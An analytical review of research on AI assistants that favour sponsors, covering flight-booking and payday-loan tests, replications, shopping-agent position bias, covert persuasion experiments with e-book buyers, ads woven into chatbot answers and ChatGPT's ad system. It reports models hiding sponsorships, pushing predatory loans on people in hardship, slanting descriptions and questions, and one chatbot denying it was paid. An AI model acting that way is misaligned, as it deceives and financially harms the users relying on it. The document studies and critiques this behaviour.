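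The researchers drew the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline couldn't explain the results. They ran 100 trials for every combination of model, reasoning setting (whether the model works through the problem before it answers) and type of customer. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Rewording the system prompt in two ways, including an instruction to "guide customers towards purchasing" sponsored flights, made no significant difference.

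This choice between two flights is one of seven conflicts of interest that Wu and colleagues set up. They drew on American advertising law and the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, which roughly require speakers to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. The table gives the results for four of the best-known models. Where it shows a range, the results varied with the reasoning setting and type of customer.

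| What the assistant did | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | 83% | 50% | 37% | 28% |
| Brought up the sponsored flight when the customer had asked to book the other one | 100% | 81–94% | 66–93% | 56–90% |
| Described the sponsored flight more favourably (of replies that brought it up) | 93–97% | 18–51% | 3–34% | 0–4% |
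| Didn't disclose the sponsorship (same replies) | 35–38% | 81–99% | 65–74% | 95–100% |
| Concealed the price (same replies) | 0% | 0–9% | 0% | 0% |
| Solved a maths problem but also promoted a sponsored study service | 47% | 0% | 39% | 25% |
| Suggested a sponsored payday loan to someone short of money | Over 60% | 71% | Over 60% | 0–1% |

Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about fares, flight times or stopovers in any reply. Omissions were a bigger problem. On average across the models in the booking test, 65% of replies that mentioned the sponsored flight didn't disclose the sponsorship, and 21% concealed the price. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never praised the sponsored flight and always gave its price, but it hardly ever disclosed the sponsorship, so customers couldn't tell why it had mentioned an expensive flight.

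The most worrying results involve payday loans, which are small, short-term loans at very high cost. The models can identify both sponsoring lenders as predatory without looking them up. The simulated users included people who couldn't pay their rent or needed insulin for a younger brother. The system prompt called for promotion only when the model believed it was "necessary for the user's benefit", but nine of the ten models in this test still suggested the loans more than 60% of the time.

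Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. According to the text, Claude 4.5 Opus with reasoning brought up the sponsored flight to 28% of poorer customers and 50% of richer ones, but the detailed results give 56% and 69%. The rate at which Gemini 3 Pro promoted study services is 31% in one place and 39% in another. These discrepancies don't change the overall findings, but small differences between models don't mean much.

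### Richer and poorer customers

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers with high-status jobs, such as neurosurgeons and executives, and 48.6% of those who worked in a warehouse, for example, or were single parents. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 57 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only two for Claude 4.5 Opus. (The paper puts Gemini's rate for poorer customers at 27%, 0% and 8% in different places. Only the 8%, paired with 65% for richer customers, fits both the 57-point gap and the 37% average.)

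The two groups differed in their reasons for travelling as well as in job status. The high-status customers were going to a concert, a professional retreat or a holiday, while the others had a family emergency or an urgent problem with a landlord. A model might reasonably treat these trips differently whatever the traveller earned.

A follow-up experiment separates money from the rest by stating the customer's wealth, from $400 to $200,000, and the website's commission, from 1% to 20% of the fare. Wu and colleagues summarised each model's choices with this formula:

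$$P(\text{sponsored}) = \sigma\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_s\right)$$

Here *c*ₛ is the sponsored fare, *c*ₙ the other fare, *w* the customer's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The function *σ* turns the total into a probability. The first fraction is the customer's loss as a share of their wealth. Overpaying by $750 takes three quarters of the money of someone with $1,000, but less than half a percent for someone with $200,000. The last term is the commission in dollars, such as $135 on a $1,350 fare at 10%. A model with a high *β* favours the sponsor less when the customer would lose a larger share of their wealth, and one with a high *γ* favours the sponsor more when the commission is larger. The value of *α* measures how much the model favours the sponsor in general.

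The published values of *α* appear to be probabilities, not the raw number in the formula. Claude 4.5 Opus has an *α* of 0 and a perfect fit, so it never recommended the sponsored flight in this experiment, whereas a raw value of 0 would mean that it did so half the time. An appendix table for a simpler version of the formula also labels the base preference as a probability. The other two coefficients give the effect of a one-standard-deviation change.

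On this reading, GPT-5.1 with reasoning recommends the sponsored flight 33% of the time in an average case. The rate rises to about 53% if the customer's loss is one standard deviation smaller, but only to about 41% if the commission is one standard deviation larger. When using reasoning, most models responded more to the customer's wealth than to the commission. But the formula predicts individual choices poorly for most of them, so the coefficients describe their behaviour only roughly.

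Inderst and Ottaviani's human advisers weigh the size of a commission against the consequences of a bad match, but most of these models barely reacted to the size of the commission. They seem to follow the request to favour the sponsor unless the customer would suffer too much. But even when the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the more expensive one 21% of the time on average. When the customer could afford neither, they did so 32% of the time on average, and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning did so in over 90% of trials.

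### Reasoning and instructions to put the customer first

Reasoning before answering did not reliably protect customers. It raised the rate of sponsored recommendations by 17.5 points for high-status customers and lowered it by 9 points for low-status customers, though the margin of error for the second change included zero. Reasoning helped most clearly with Claude 4.5 Opus, which almost never recommended the sponsored flight when it reasoned. Its average across both conditions was 28%, which implies a rate of about 56% without reasoning. In the maths test, however, reasoning raised the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers that promoted a study service from 13% to 74%.

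Model size had no consistent effect on how well models treated customers. Larger models treated customers better than smaller ones in the Claude and Gemini families, and slightly better in the GPT family, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

Wu and colleagues also kept the sponsorship request in the system prompt but added a sentence telling the model to act only in the customer's best interests. Most models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but many still recommended it sometimes. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases in more than 90% of trials. Claude 4.5 Opus without reasoning became less likely to favour the sponsor whether the added sentence told it to serve only the customer or only the website. An operator can't assume that an instruction to put users first will work on a particular model without testing it.

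### The objection that the models only did as asked

The travel blog View from the Wing objects, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, that the study by Wu and colleagues shows only that language models follow instructions, which is arguably good for safety. It adds that the researchers treat the cheapest flight as the best, although a well-paid traveller might gladly pay more to fly Emirates.

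The point about airlines is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose sponsors at random, so the better airline was as likely to be the cheap one as the sponsored one, and quality can't justify consistently preferring the sponsor. The point about instructions is mostly right for the flights but less convincing for the payday loans, because the researchers asked the models to promote the loans only when that would help the user. Claude 4.5 Opus received the same prompt and almost never suggested the loans.

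The flight test has other weaknesses. The model had to suggest a single flight, and in many trials the prompt also told it to add nothing else, so it couldn't mention the cheaper fare or disclose the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues also don't report how often the models pick the more expensive flight without the instruction to favour a sponsor, so the 50% for GPT-5.1 doesn't show how much the instruction changed its choices.

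The researchers wrote the prompts, so the study does not show that any company gives its assistant such instructions. Using a similar prompt in ChatGPT would break OpenAI's promise of answer independence. The results do show that, with many of these models, a company would often need only one sentence, hidden from the customer, to make the assistant favour a sponsor.

### A repeat with twelve models

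Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten models whose weights anyone can download, plus OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They worked from the published description and at first got some very different results, which they traced to three mistakes in their own software:

- They used another language model to classify the replies but limited its output to 64 tokens. It used them all on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict, so the rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7%, when the original results had led them to expect about 65%.
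- Some models put their answer in an unexpected part of the output, and the software recorded a blank. This made the models seem less likely to bring up the sponsored flight.
- The classifier also read the models' private reasoning, found the word "sponsoring" there and concluded that the customer had been informed. The rate of undisclosed sponsorship came out at 3%, compared with roughly 96% in the original.

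Anyone who had made only the third mistake would have reported that the models were almost perfectly honest about sponsorship.

With these errors fixed, the ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten recommended it more often to high-status customers. The average still depended on the classifier. It was 47% when GPT-4o classified the replies and 71% when the smaller GPT-4o-mini classified the same replies. Results differed even more for disclosure. GPT-4o detected undisclosed sponsorship in 33% of all replies in the booking test, while another model detected it in only 5%. Wu and colleagues used only GPT-4o to judge disclosure, which makes their 65% figure less certain.

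The repeat also confirmed that the customer's wealth affects recommendations more than the commission does. GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight to 10–15% of customers with $500 and 88–93% of those with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by no more than 5 percentage points at any level of wealth.

Maier and colleagues also report that their estimate of *α* for this model, 0.81, is within five points of the original 0.86. But their 0.81 is the raw value in the formula, which corresponds to a probability of 69%, while the original 0.86 appears to be a probability already. If so, the two estimates are about 17 points apart.

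### What a customer can do about it

Maier and colleagues then tested four short requests that a customer could add to the message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Customer's added request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
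| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral comparison table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The table probably explains only part of the effect, despite the paper's title. The last request also tells the model to pick the cheapest flight, and asking for that without a table worked nearly as well on the open models. Choosing by price is easy when there are two similar flights, but the runner with a bad knee has no equally simple rule for choosing a shoe. A comparison table also can't help if the assistant never retrieved the cheaper pairs. Still, the request takes little effort and is worth trying.

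Asking for an independent adviser worked least well, and two of the open models recommended the sponsored flight about as often as before. The assistant's role may still matter. According to Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Wadi and Ma (2026) varied whom a shopping agent acts for. They give their finding in their title, *Whom Do AI Agents Work For? Role Assignment Induces Sponsorship Bias in LLM Recommenders*. If the assigned role does affect bias, results for a booking website's assistant may not carry over to a general assistant that works for the user.

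None of these requests helps someone who doesn't suspect a conflict of interest. Maier and colleagues see the payday loans as the clearest case, because a person in financial trouble is poorly placed to shop around. When they repeated the test, 95.8% of the open models' replies and all 200 of the OpenAI models' replies mentioned payday lending. But they counted replies by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against such loans would also count. They checked 30 replies by hand and put the overcount at under 2%. Thirty is too few to establish that, because even if none of the 30 were wrong, the true error rate could be nearly 10%.

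### Agents that shop without a sponsor instruction

A shop can influence an assistant it doesn't control by changing the page the assistant reads. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly changed the products' positions, prices and ratings, and added tags such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose a product for a typical buyer, with no instruction about sponsors.

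All three models were less likely to buy a product tagged "Sponsored" and more likely to buy one tagged "Overall Pick". They also favoured the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds against each rival by about 3.4. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the leftmost column, while Claude preferred the middle two. Telling a model to ignore position didn't reduce these preferences much. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

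A shop that knew this could get around the models' reluctance to buy sponsored products by selling the best positions or its own endorsement. Sellers can also influence what the models buy. Allouah and colleagues had another language model rewrite product descriptions to appeal to these agents, and in a quarter of the experiments a single rewrite significantly increased the product's share of purchases.

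Their work also gives some idea of the missing baseline in the flight test. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time, but these errors became rarer as the price difference grew. With fares as far apart as those Wu and colleagues used, most models would probably pick the cheaper flight if they weren't told to favour a sponsor.

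A newer model was also vulnerable to paid placement. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests computer-using agents in situations where the platform's interests differ from the user's. In its mock shop, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low setting, made the best purchase every time when there were no sponsored slots, but only 63.3% of the time when labelled sponsored products appeared near the top of the results. In one test, moving a worse product into a sponsored slot increased the number of times the agent bought it from 0 in 60 to 48 in 60. This seems to conflict with the penalty that Allouah and colleagues found for "Sponsored" tags. However, they varied tag and position separately, whereas a sponsored slot combines the two, so the better position may outweigh the tag.

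Models can also favour a company when neither an operator nor a web page prompts them to. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined models' career advice to people who worked for the model's maker or had an offer from it. All the Anthropic models were substantially biased towards their maker, the OpenAI models weren't, and Gemini was slightly biased against its maker. The bias came partly from which research the answers cited and partly from how they interpreted it. For instance, an answer can use research on how employees can reshape a dull job to support accepting a new role, or emphasise its limits to support staying in the current one. Anthropic's models are therefore not neutral in general, even though Claude 4.5 Opus refused to promote payday loans.

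### A biased question in place of a biased answer

An assistant can also favour a sponsor through the questions it asks. Suppose the sponsor's running shoe has the best cushioning and a rival's is much more durable. If the assistant asks only whether cushioning matters more than colour, most runners will truthfully say cushioning, and the sponsor's shoe will look like the obvious choice.

Li tested this with GPT-6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, and 40 invented shopping cases. In each, the model asked a simulated customer one question about two products. A separate recommender was given the question, the answer and the product data, but not the sponsor's identity. The recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases when the questioner had a neutral instruction. Telling the questioner that the platform would benefit from one product, but that it should remain helpful, changed none of the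 choices. When the questioner was told to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out the rival's, the share rose to 70%. Compared with the neutral instruction, this left the customer worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

The mild instruction failed, which is encouraging, but that isn't evidence that newer models resist sponsors better than those in the flight test. Slanting a question takes more planning than naming a sponsored flight, and the models weren't told to do it. All the cases also followed the same template, with two products and three numerical ratings.

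The one-sided questions would be hard to catch by reading the final recommendation. Another language model reviewed 20 of these conversations and rated every recommendation as consistent with what the customer had said, including five that were clearly poor choices for them. It detected the problem only when it was also told to check whether the question had covered the important differences between the products.

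## Experiments on how people respond to sponsored chatbots

In most of those tests the customer was simulated, so no real person had to decide whether to follow the advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied the choices of 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, priced from about $3 to $10, and expected to receive it after the study. They ran two experiments, in January and February 2026, and registered their predictions beforehand.

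The software randomly marked one in five of the books it displayed as sponsored. On average, sponsored books therefore suited readers as well as the others did, so any extra demand for them must have come from the promotion.

One group used an ordinary search page with ten results at a time, where two sponsored books took the top places without a label. The other four groups chatted with an assistant that ran on one of five models: Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235B, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2 or GPT-5.2. For each search the assistant retrieved five books and displayed them in a row that people could swipe through. These groups differed in how the assistant promoted the sponsored book:

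- In the placement group, the sponsored book came first, but every book kept its original catalogue description.
- In the persuasion group, the assistant wrote the descriptions itself. Its system prompt told it to "strongly nudge" people towards the sponsored book and never to mention the sponsorship.
- In the labelled group, the assistant tried just as hard to persuade, but participants got a warning that it would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside them.
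- In the concealed group, the assistant also had to hide what it was doing, for instance by keeping its descriptions similar in length.

### Position and persuasion

After the task, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, towards which books. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

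| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. The search group picked one barely more often, and the placement group's rate wasn't significantly higher than the search group's. So position seems to have influenced people much less than it influenced the shopping agents that Allouah and colleagues tested, which strongly favoured some positions on the page.

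Persuasion raised the share of shoppers who chose sponsored products from 26.8% to 61.2%. Tobias Werner and colleagues had reported in 2024 that a conversational system could steer consumers without their noticing. But Salvi and colleagues point out that the early experiments used choices between two options or constrained laboratory settings, rather than a catalogue of thousands of real products.

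The paper's headline result is that the rate was nearly three times as high in the persuasion group as in the search group. Those groups differed in both the chat and the slanted descriptions. Since the chat alone made little difference, most of the effect must come from the descriptions. No group saw a search page with descriptions slanted by the same models, which might have raised the rate nearly as much.

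All five models were effective. In the persuasion group, the share of people choosing a sponsored book ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5, though with about 80 people per model the differences weren't statistically significant. Claude's result is surprising because the same model almost never praised the sponsored flight in Wu and colleagues' test. The instructions here were much more forceful and said that participants had consented to being deceived. But the prompt for the labelled group left out that assurance, and 56% of Claude users in that group still chose a sponsored book.

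### Faint praise for the other books

The researchers sorted the assistants' persuasion techniques into six that made a book more appealing and five that made it less appealing. Three other language models checked every description for each technique, and the researchers counted a technique only if all three models detected it. On a sample of 75 descriptions, the models' classifications closely matched those of two human readers.

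The assistants used superlatives or emotional language for almost every sponsored book and almost no others. They also cited a book's popularity or made claims about its reception that nobody could check against the catalogue. Outright falsehoods, such as an inflated rating, were only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books. A rule against false claims would therefore have prohibited very little of this behaviour. The same was true in the flight test, where the models omitted facts but didn't misstate them.

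The techniques most closely linked to success were less obvious. The table shows how much more often the assistants used each one on the books named in the second column.

| Technique | Used mainly on | Gap with persuasion (points) | Gap with concealed persuasion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats and warnings | Other books | 55 | 38 |
| Flat, minimal descriptions | Other books | 42 | 8 |
| Links to the reader's stated tastes | Sponsored books | 65 | 33 |

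An assistant might add a caveat about a rival book, such as that some readers found it slow, or describe it flatly, as a collection of horror stories. Caveats about rival books most strongly predicted that someone would choose the sponsored one, followed by flat descriptions and then by links to the reader's tastes. The experiment left the use of each technique up to the models, so these are correlations. A model might add more caveats when a reader already seems easy to persuade.

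Still, it fits the earlier running-shoe example, in which an assistant praised the sponsor's cushioning and didn't mention two cheaper pairs. An inspector who checked only what the assistant wrote about the sponsor would miss the omission.

### Why the labels did so little

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, from 61.2% to 55.5%, which wasn't statistically significant. The labels may still have helped somewhat, since the margin of error runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4. The labelled group took part in February and the comparison group in January, so the groups could have differed in other ways. The labels did not undo most of the persuasion, since the labelled group still chose sponsored books about twice as often as the placement group.

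One possible reason is that the label appeared only on the sponsored book, while much of the slant was in the descriptions of the other four. Readers who discounted the praise for the sponsored book would still have been comparing it with books that the assistant had deliberately made sound dull. Some assistants also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Salvi and colleagues offer a related explanation, that people may have noticed that a book was sponsored without realising that the assistant's arguments were part of the promotion.

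They also treat the detection accuracy of 35.1% as a sign that, even with labels, most people didn't know which products the assistant was promoting. But participants were asked whether they had noticed "any bias". Someone who saw the label might have answered no because they considered a disclosed ad to be advertising, not bias. The figure therefore doesn't show how many people overlooked the labels.

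The question about bias works better for the groups without labels. In the persuasion group, 22% reported bias, and they usually named the favoured books correctly. In the search and placement groups, about 11% reported bias but did little better than chance at naming the favoured books, so some people evidently suspect bias whatever they see. In the concealed group, 14.6% reported bias, which wasn't significantly above that level.

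The earlier example assumed that steering a purchase earned the company $6 and that a user was worth $40 in future profit. Compared with placement alone, persuasion produced about 34 extra sponsored choices per 100 shoppers and about 12 extra people who reported bias. Under the example's assumptions, the company would gain $204 and lose $240 if half of those people left. Concealed persuasion produced about 14 extra choices and four extra people who reported bias, so the company would gain $84 and lose $80 if half of them left. The dollar figures are invented and the $4 net gain is tiny, but the example shows how a company could prefer concealed persuasion even though it persuades fewer people.

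A company that relied on users' satisfaction ratings wouldn't have noticed the problem either. People in the persuasion group rated their experience 4.16 out of 5, the same as those in the placement group and higher than the 3.85 for search.

### A dollar or the book

After the task, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed the experiment's purpose, identified the sponsored books and offered the same choice again. If the assistants had talked people into books they didn't want, those people should have been keen to take the money.

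| Group | Kept the book at first | Kept it after learning the truth | Switched to $1, of those who first kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | 31.8% | 8% |
| Chat, placement only | 30.3% | 27.0% | 11% |
| Chat, persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% | 17% |
| Chat, persuasion with a warning and labels | 38.8% | 33.8% | 15% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% | 16% |

The differences in the first column aren't statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models generated "genuine conviction" and didn't just pressure people into a choice. That seems right, but people can be convinced to choose something that doesn't benefit them. The assistant had just spent several minutes praising the book, and people who believed the praise would want to keep it, just as the runner who overpaid for shoes would have been happy with them at the till.

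A better test would ask people what they thought of the book after reading it. The researchers couldn't do this because they discovered after the experiment that they couldn't deliver the e-books, so they paid participants the retail price instead. Nobody knew this while choosing, so it didn't affect the results, but there is no evidence on whether the steered participants chose worse books.

The share of people who kept their book fell by about five points in the three persuasion groups once they learned how the assistant had influenced them. This fall is the closest thing to a measure of regret, and it looks small because most people had already taken the dollar. In the persuasion group, 26 of the 152 people who first kept their book, or about one in six, then gave it up. The proportion was probably higher among those with a sponsored book, since the others had less reason to reconsider.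 Some may have been annoyed at the deception rather than disappointed with the book. The share fell just as much in the labelled group, although the researchers had warned these people from the start. Either the warning hadn't told them what they needed to know, or the word "manipulation" put them off.

The assistants also didn't get significantly more people to keep a book, although Salvi and colleagues had predicted that chat would. Persuasion mainly changed which book people chose. In a real shop, the sponsor's gain would have come largely at the expense of other publishers, which gives every publisher a reason to pay for the same treatment.

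The first column also shows that participants had little at stake. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet nearly two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book. In a pilot, almost everyone took the money when offered $2. People who care so little about a book may let an assistant choose it for them, but they would probably compare more carefully before spending $160 of their own money on shoes.

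Salvi and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They tested one cheap type of product in one session, and a real purchase involves costs that their task left out. Over many sessions, people might come to trust an assistant more or grow suspicious of it. Choosing sponsors at random may also have made persuasion harder than in practice, because a real advertiser would pay to reach readers who already like that kind of book.

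### Ads woven into everyday answers

People mostly use assistants for tasks other than shopping, and ads can appear in the results, such as a meal plan or a job application. Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that inserts such ads and described it in *GenAI Advertising* (2024). They published the study in a journal in 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*.

The system assigns each request to one of 576 topics, such as tourist destinations, and builds a profile of the user's age, interests and personality from the conversation. It then picks one of ten products for that topic at random, as a stand-in for an auction. If the product is relevant, the language model is instructed to work it subtly into its answer.

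The researchers told 179 participants that they were assessing a chatbot's personality. Each person used either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 for a few short tasks, such as planning a trip or drafting a cover letter. The session took about half an hour, including questionnaires. A third of the participants saw no ads, a third saw unlabelled ads, and the rest saw ads with a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the answer. The link opened an explanation of why the ad had appeared.

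People rated a GPT-4o chatbot as more helpful and credible when its answers included ads, and rated it highest when the ads were unlabelled. Some mistook the advertisers' links for sources. But when GPT-4o itself judged answers from a smaller model, it scored those with ads lower in every category. The weaker GPT-3.5 was worse at working ads into its answers, and participants liked the products it advertised least.

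Between 67% and 88% of the people who saw ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant saw the online course providers Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. The assumption was reasonable, because language models also mention well-known brands when nobody has paid for the mention. For the same reason, people find ads within an answer hard to recognise even when they read it carefully.

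The label helped only some participants. About half of those shown it said they noticed it, and hardly anyone clicked on it. The 2024 paper gives the number who clicked as three in one place and four in another, and a later presentation by Tang and colleagues gives it as two. About 18 people asked the chatbot itself about the ads or told it to stop. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. A label in the corner of the screen is of limited use if people ask the chatbot instead and it answers falsely.

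An ad woven into one chatbot's response could have harmed the user even without leading to a purchase. A teacher asked for help with a cover letter, and the chatbot added a sentence about creating classroom materials with Canva, a design service. If the teacher hadn't noticed it, an employer would have read an advertisement, and perhaps an untrue claim, under the teacher's name.

With only about 30 people in each of the six groups, small differences in ratings mean little. The chatbot also advertised at every opportunity, nearly eight times per conversation, so a company that advertised less often might annoy people less and be harder to catch. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, argue that chatbots "could easily be used for covert advertising to manipulate their human users". The 2024 version of the study supports the claim about covert advertising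 but gives less support to the claim about manipulation, because it collected ratings, comments and chat logs and didn't measure what people bought. One participant whom Tang and colleagues quote as evidence of manipulation planned to try a meal plan, which doesn't show that an advertiser gained anything.

The study shows that people judge the answers and the advertising differently. Participants rated the chatbot highly while they didn't know about the ads, but many called the idea of ads in answers intrusive or manipulative once the researchers asked about it. Surveys that find strong opposition to such ads, such as the one by Xu and colleagues, may therefore be weak evidence of whether people would stop using an assistant that hid its ads well.

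### Labels on news sites and search pages

Readers of news sites also have trouble recognising advertising that looks like the content around it. In *Reducing Native Advertising Deception* (2019), Michelle Amazeen and Bartosz Wojdynski showed a sponsored news article to a representative sample of 738 American adults, and fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising. Those who did were more likely to mentally argue against it.

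A label can make readers more critical of a sponsored article if they notice and understand it, and clearer wording reduced clicks in Edelman and Gilchrist's experiment with search ads. In both cases, unlike in the book experiment, the sponsor influenced only the ad, so a label could cover all of that influence. An assistant that favours a sponsor can also slant the rest of what it writes. Labels therefore seem more promising for ads kept separate from the assistant's answers, provided people see the labels.

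### Persuasion outside shopping

Other experiments confirm that language models can be very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show that the systems affected people's behavior as well as their stated beliefs.

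But the sizes of these effects don't carry over to shopping, where people should be easier to steer. People often hold political views for years and defend them when challenged, whereas few participants in the book experiment are likely to have started with a firm preference among five unfamiliar novels. A charity also has to persuade people to give away money they had planned to keep, while a shop's AI assistant only has to redirect a purchase they already want to make.

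Other differences suggest the opposite. A buyer eventually receives the product, can return it and may remember who recommended it, while someone who changes their mind about a tax rarely gets such clear feedback. Shoppers can also check an assistant's claims against prices and reviews, though participants in the book experiment were told not to search the web.

The methods of persuasion may also differ. Thomas Costello and colleagues found that a language model talked people out of conspiracy theories mainly by using facts and evidence. In the book experiment, the descriptions of sponsored books used less analytical language and sounded more confident than the others. Evidence that AI can change minds with good arguments is therefore a poor guide to how an assistant promotes a mediocre product.

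Shoppers in the book experiment also had to choose one of the books the assistant displayed, whereas people outside a laboratory can ignore an ad. Training Meta's ad-writing model on clicks raised the click rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. That test compared two models that were both meant to write good ads, and its readers knew they were looking at advertising, so it doesn't contradict the jump from 27% to 61%. An assistant's effect on real purchases could lie anywhere between these two results, depending on how many people ask it what to buy and then take the first suggestion.

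## What the advertising systems now in use do

The largest live trial so far of ads beside an assistant's answers is in ChatGPT. OpenAI announced the trial on 16 January 2026, two days after Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). The table shows how the trial grew.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 9 February | Test begins in the United States, for logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans |
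| 26 March | OpenAI announces ads in Canada, Australia and New Zealand |
| May | Advertisers can bid per click and buy ads through a self-service website |
| 11 August | Ads have launched in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea |
| 31 August | Revenue reaches an annual rate of $1 billion, with ads in over 40 countries |
| September | OpenAI starts testing sponsored agents with selected American advertisers |
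| 21 October | Ads reach 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns |

Most of these dates come from two OpenAI posts, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) and *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The last two rows come from Geo News (2026).

OpenAI's ad revenue has grown quickly but is far below the company's goals, which were $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Annualized revenue was $1 billion at the end of August and $3 billion in December. Even at a rate of $1 billion for the first eight months and $3 billion for the last four, ads would have brought in less than $1.7 billion over the year.

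OpenAI still has room to show more ads in ChatGPT. In autumn 2026, fewer than half of the people who could be shown ads were seeing them, and the share in the United States was 43.4%, according to Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026).

### Five principles

OpenAI wrote five principles for ads before it tested any. The first, mission alignment, justifies ads as a way to pay for free access. Answer independence is the promise that ads don't influence what ChatGPT says. Conversation privacy means that advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, but not users' chats. Choice and control lets users dismiss an ad, find out why they were shown it and turn off personalisation.

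The fifth principle puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. In January it also included a promise not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. When OpenAI restated the principles in February, the section on long-term value described how useful ads could be and omitted that promise. Asad Awan, who leads OpenAI's ads team, has since said that the company isn't using ads to keep people on ChatGPT longer, according to AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*. His claim is narrower than the January promise because it covers the ads but not the assistant itself.

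OpenAI also excludes some users and topics. It shows no ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18, so the rule depends on how accurately it predicts age. In February, a spokesperson said the next round of tests would include logged-out users, according to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*. OpenAI has less information for predicting those users' ages.

OpenAI's original rule, from February, was that ads couldn't appear near sensitive subjects "like health, mental health or politics". By October, OpenAI had trained models to distinguish someone discussing their own mental health from someone learning about mental illness in general, and AdExchanger reports that an ad might be acceptable in the second case. This is a looser rule, or at least a looser reading of the original. The distinction is also hard to apply, because people who suspect they are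 depressed often begin by asking about depression in general.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

Two OpenAI engineers, Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, described the system in a blog post on 21 October. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* covers the early steps, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) covers the later ones:

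1. A language model called the orchestrator reads the conversation and writes search queries for ads. If someone asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products, it may search for "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", although the user never connected the two. If personalisation is on, it also uses "nonsensitive information" from past chats.
2. The system retrieves ads that match the queries. Advertisers can describe the situations that suit their ad, but these hints don't guarantee that it will appear in them.
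3. Filters remove ads that break OpenAI's policies, miss the advertiser's chosen audience or exceed its budget. The system checks the rest for relevance and engagement.
4. The remaining ads enter an auction.
5. A final check drops any ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. A separate model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the answer.

The process can also end without an ad, which the engineers call "an ordinary, successful outcome". That is better for users than the auction by Xu and colleagues, in which the platform sets the number of ads in advance.

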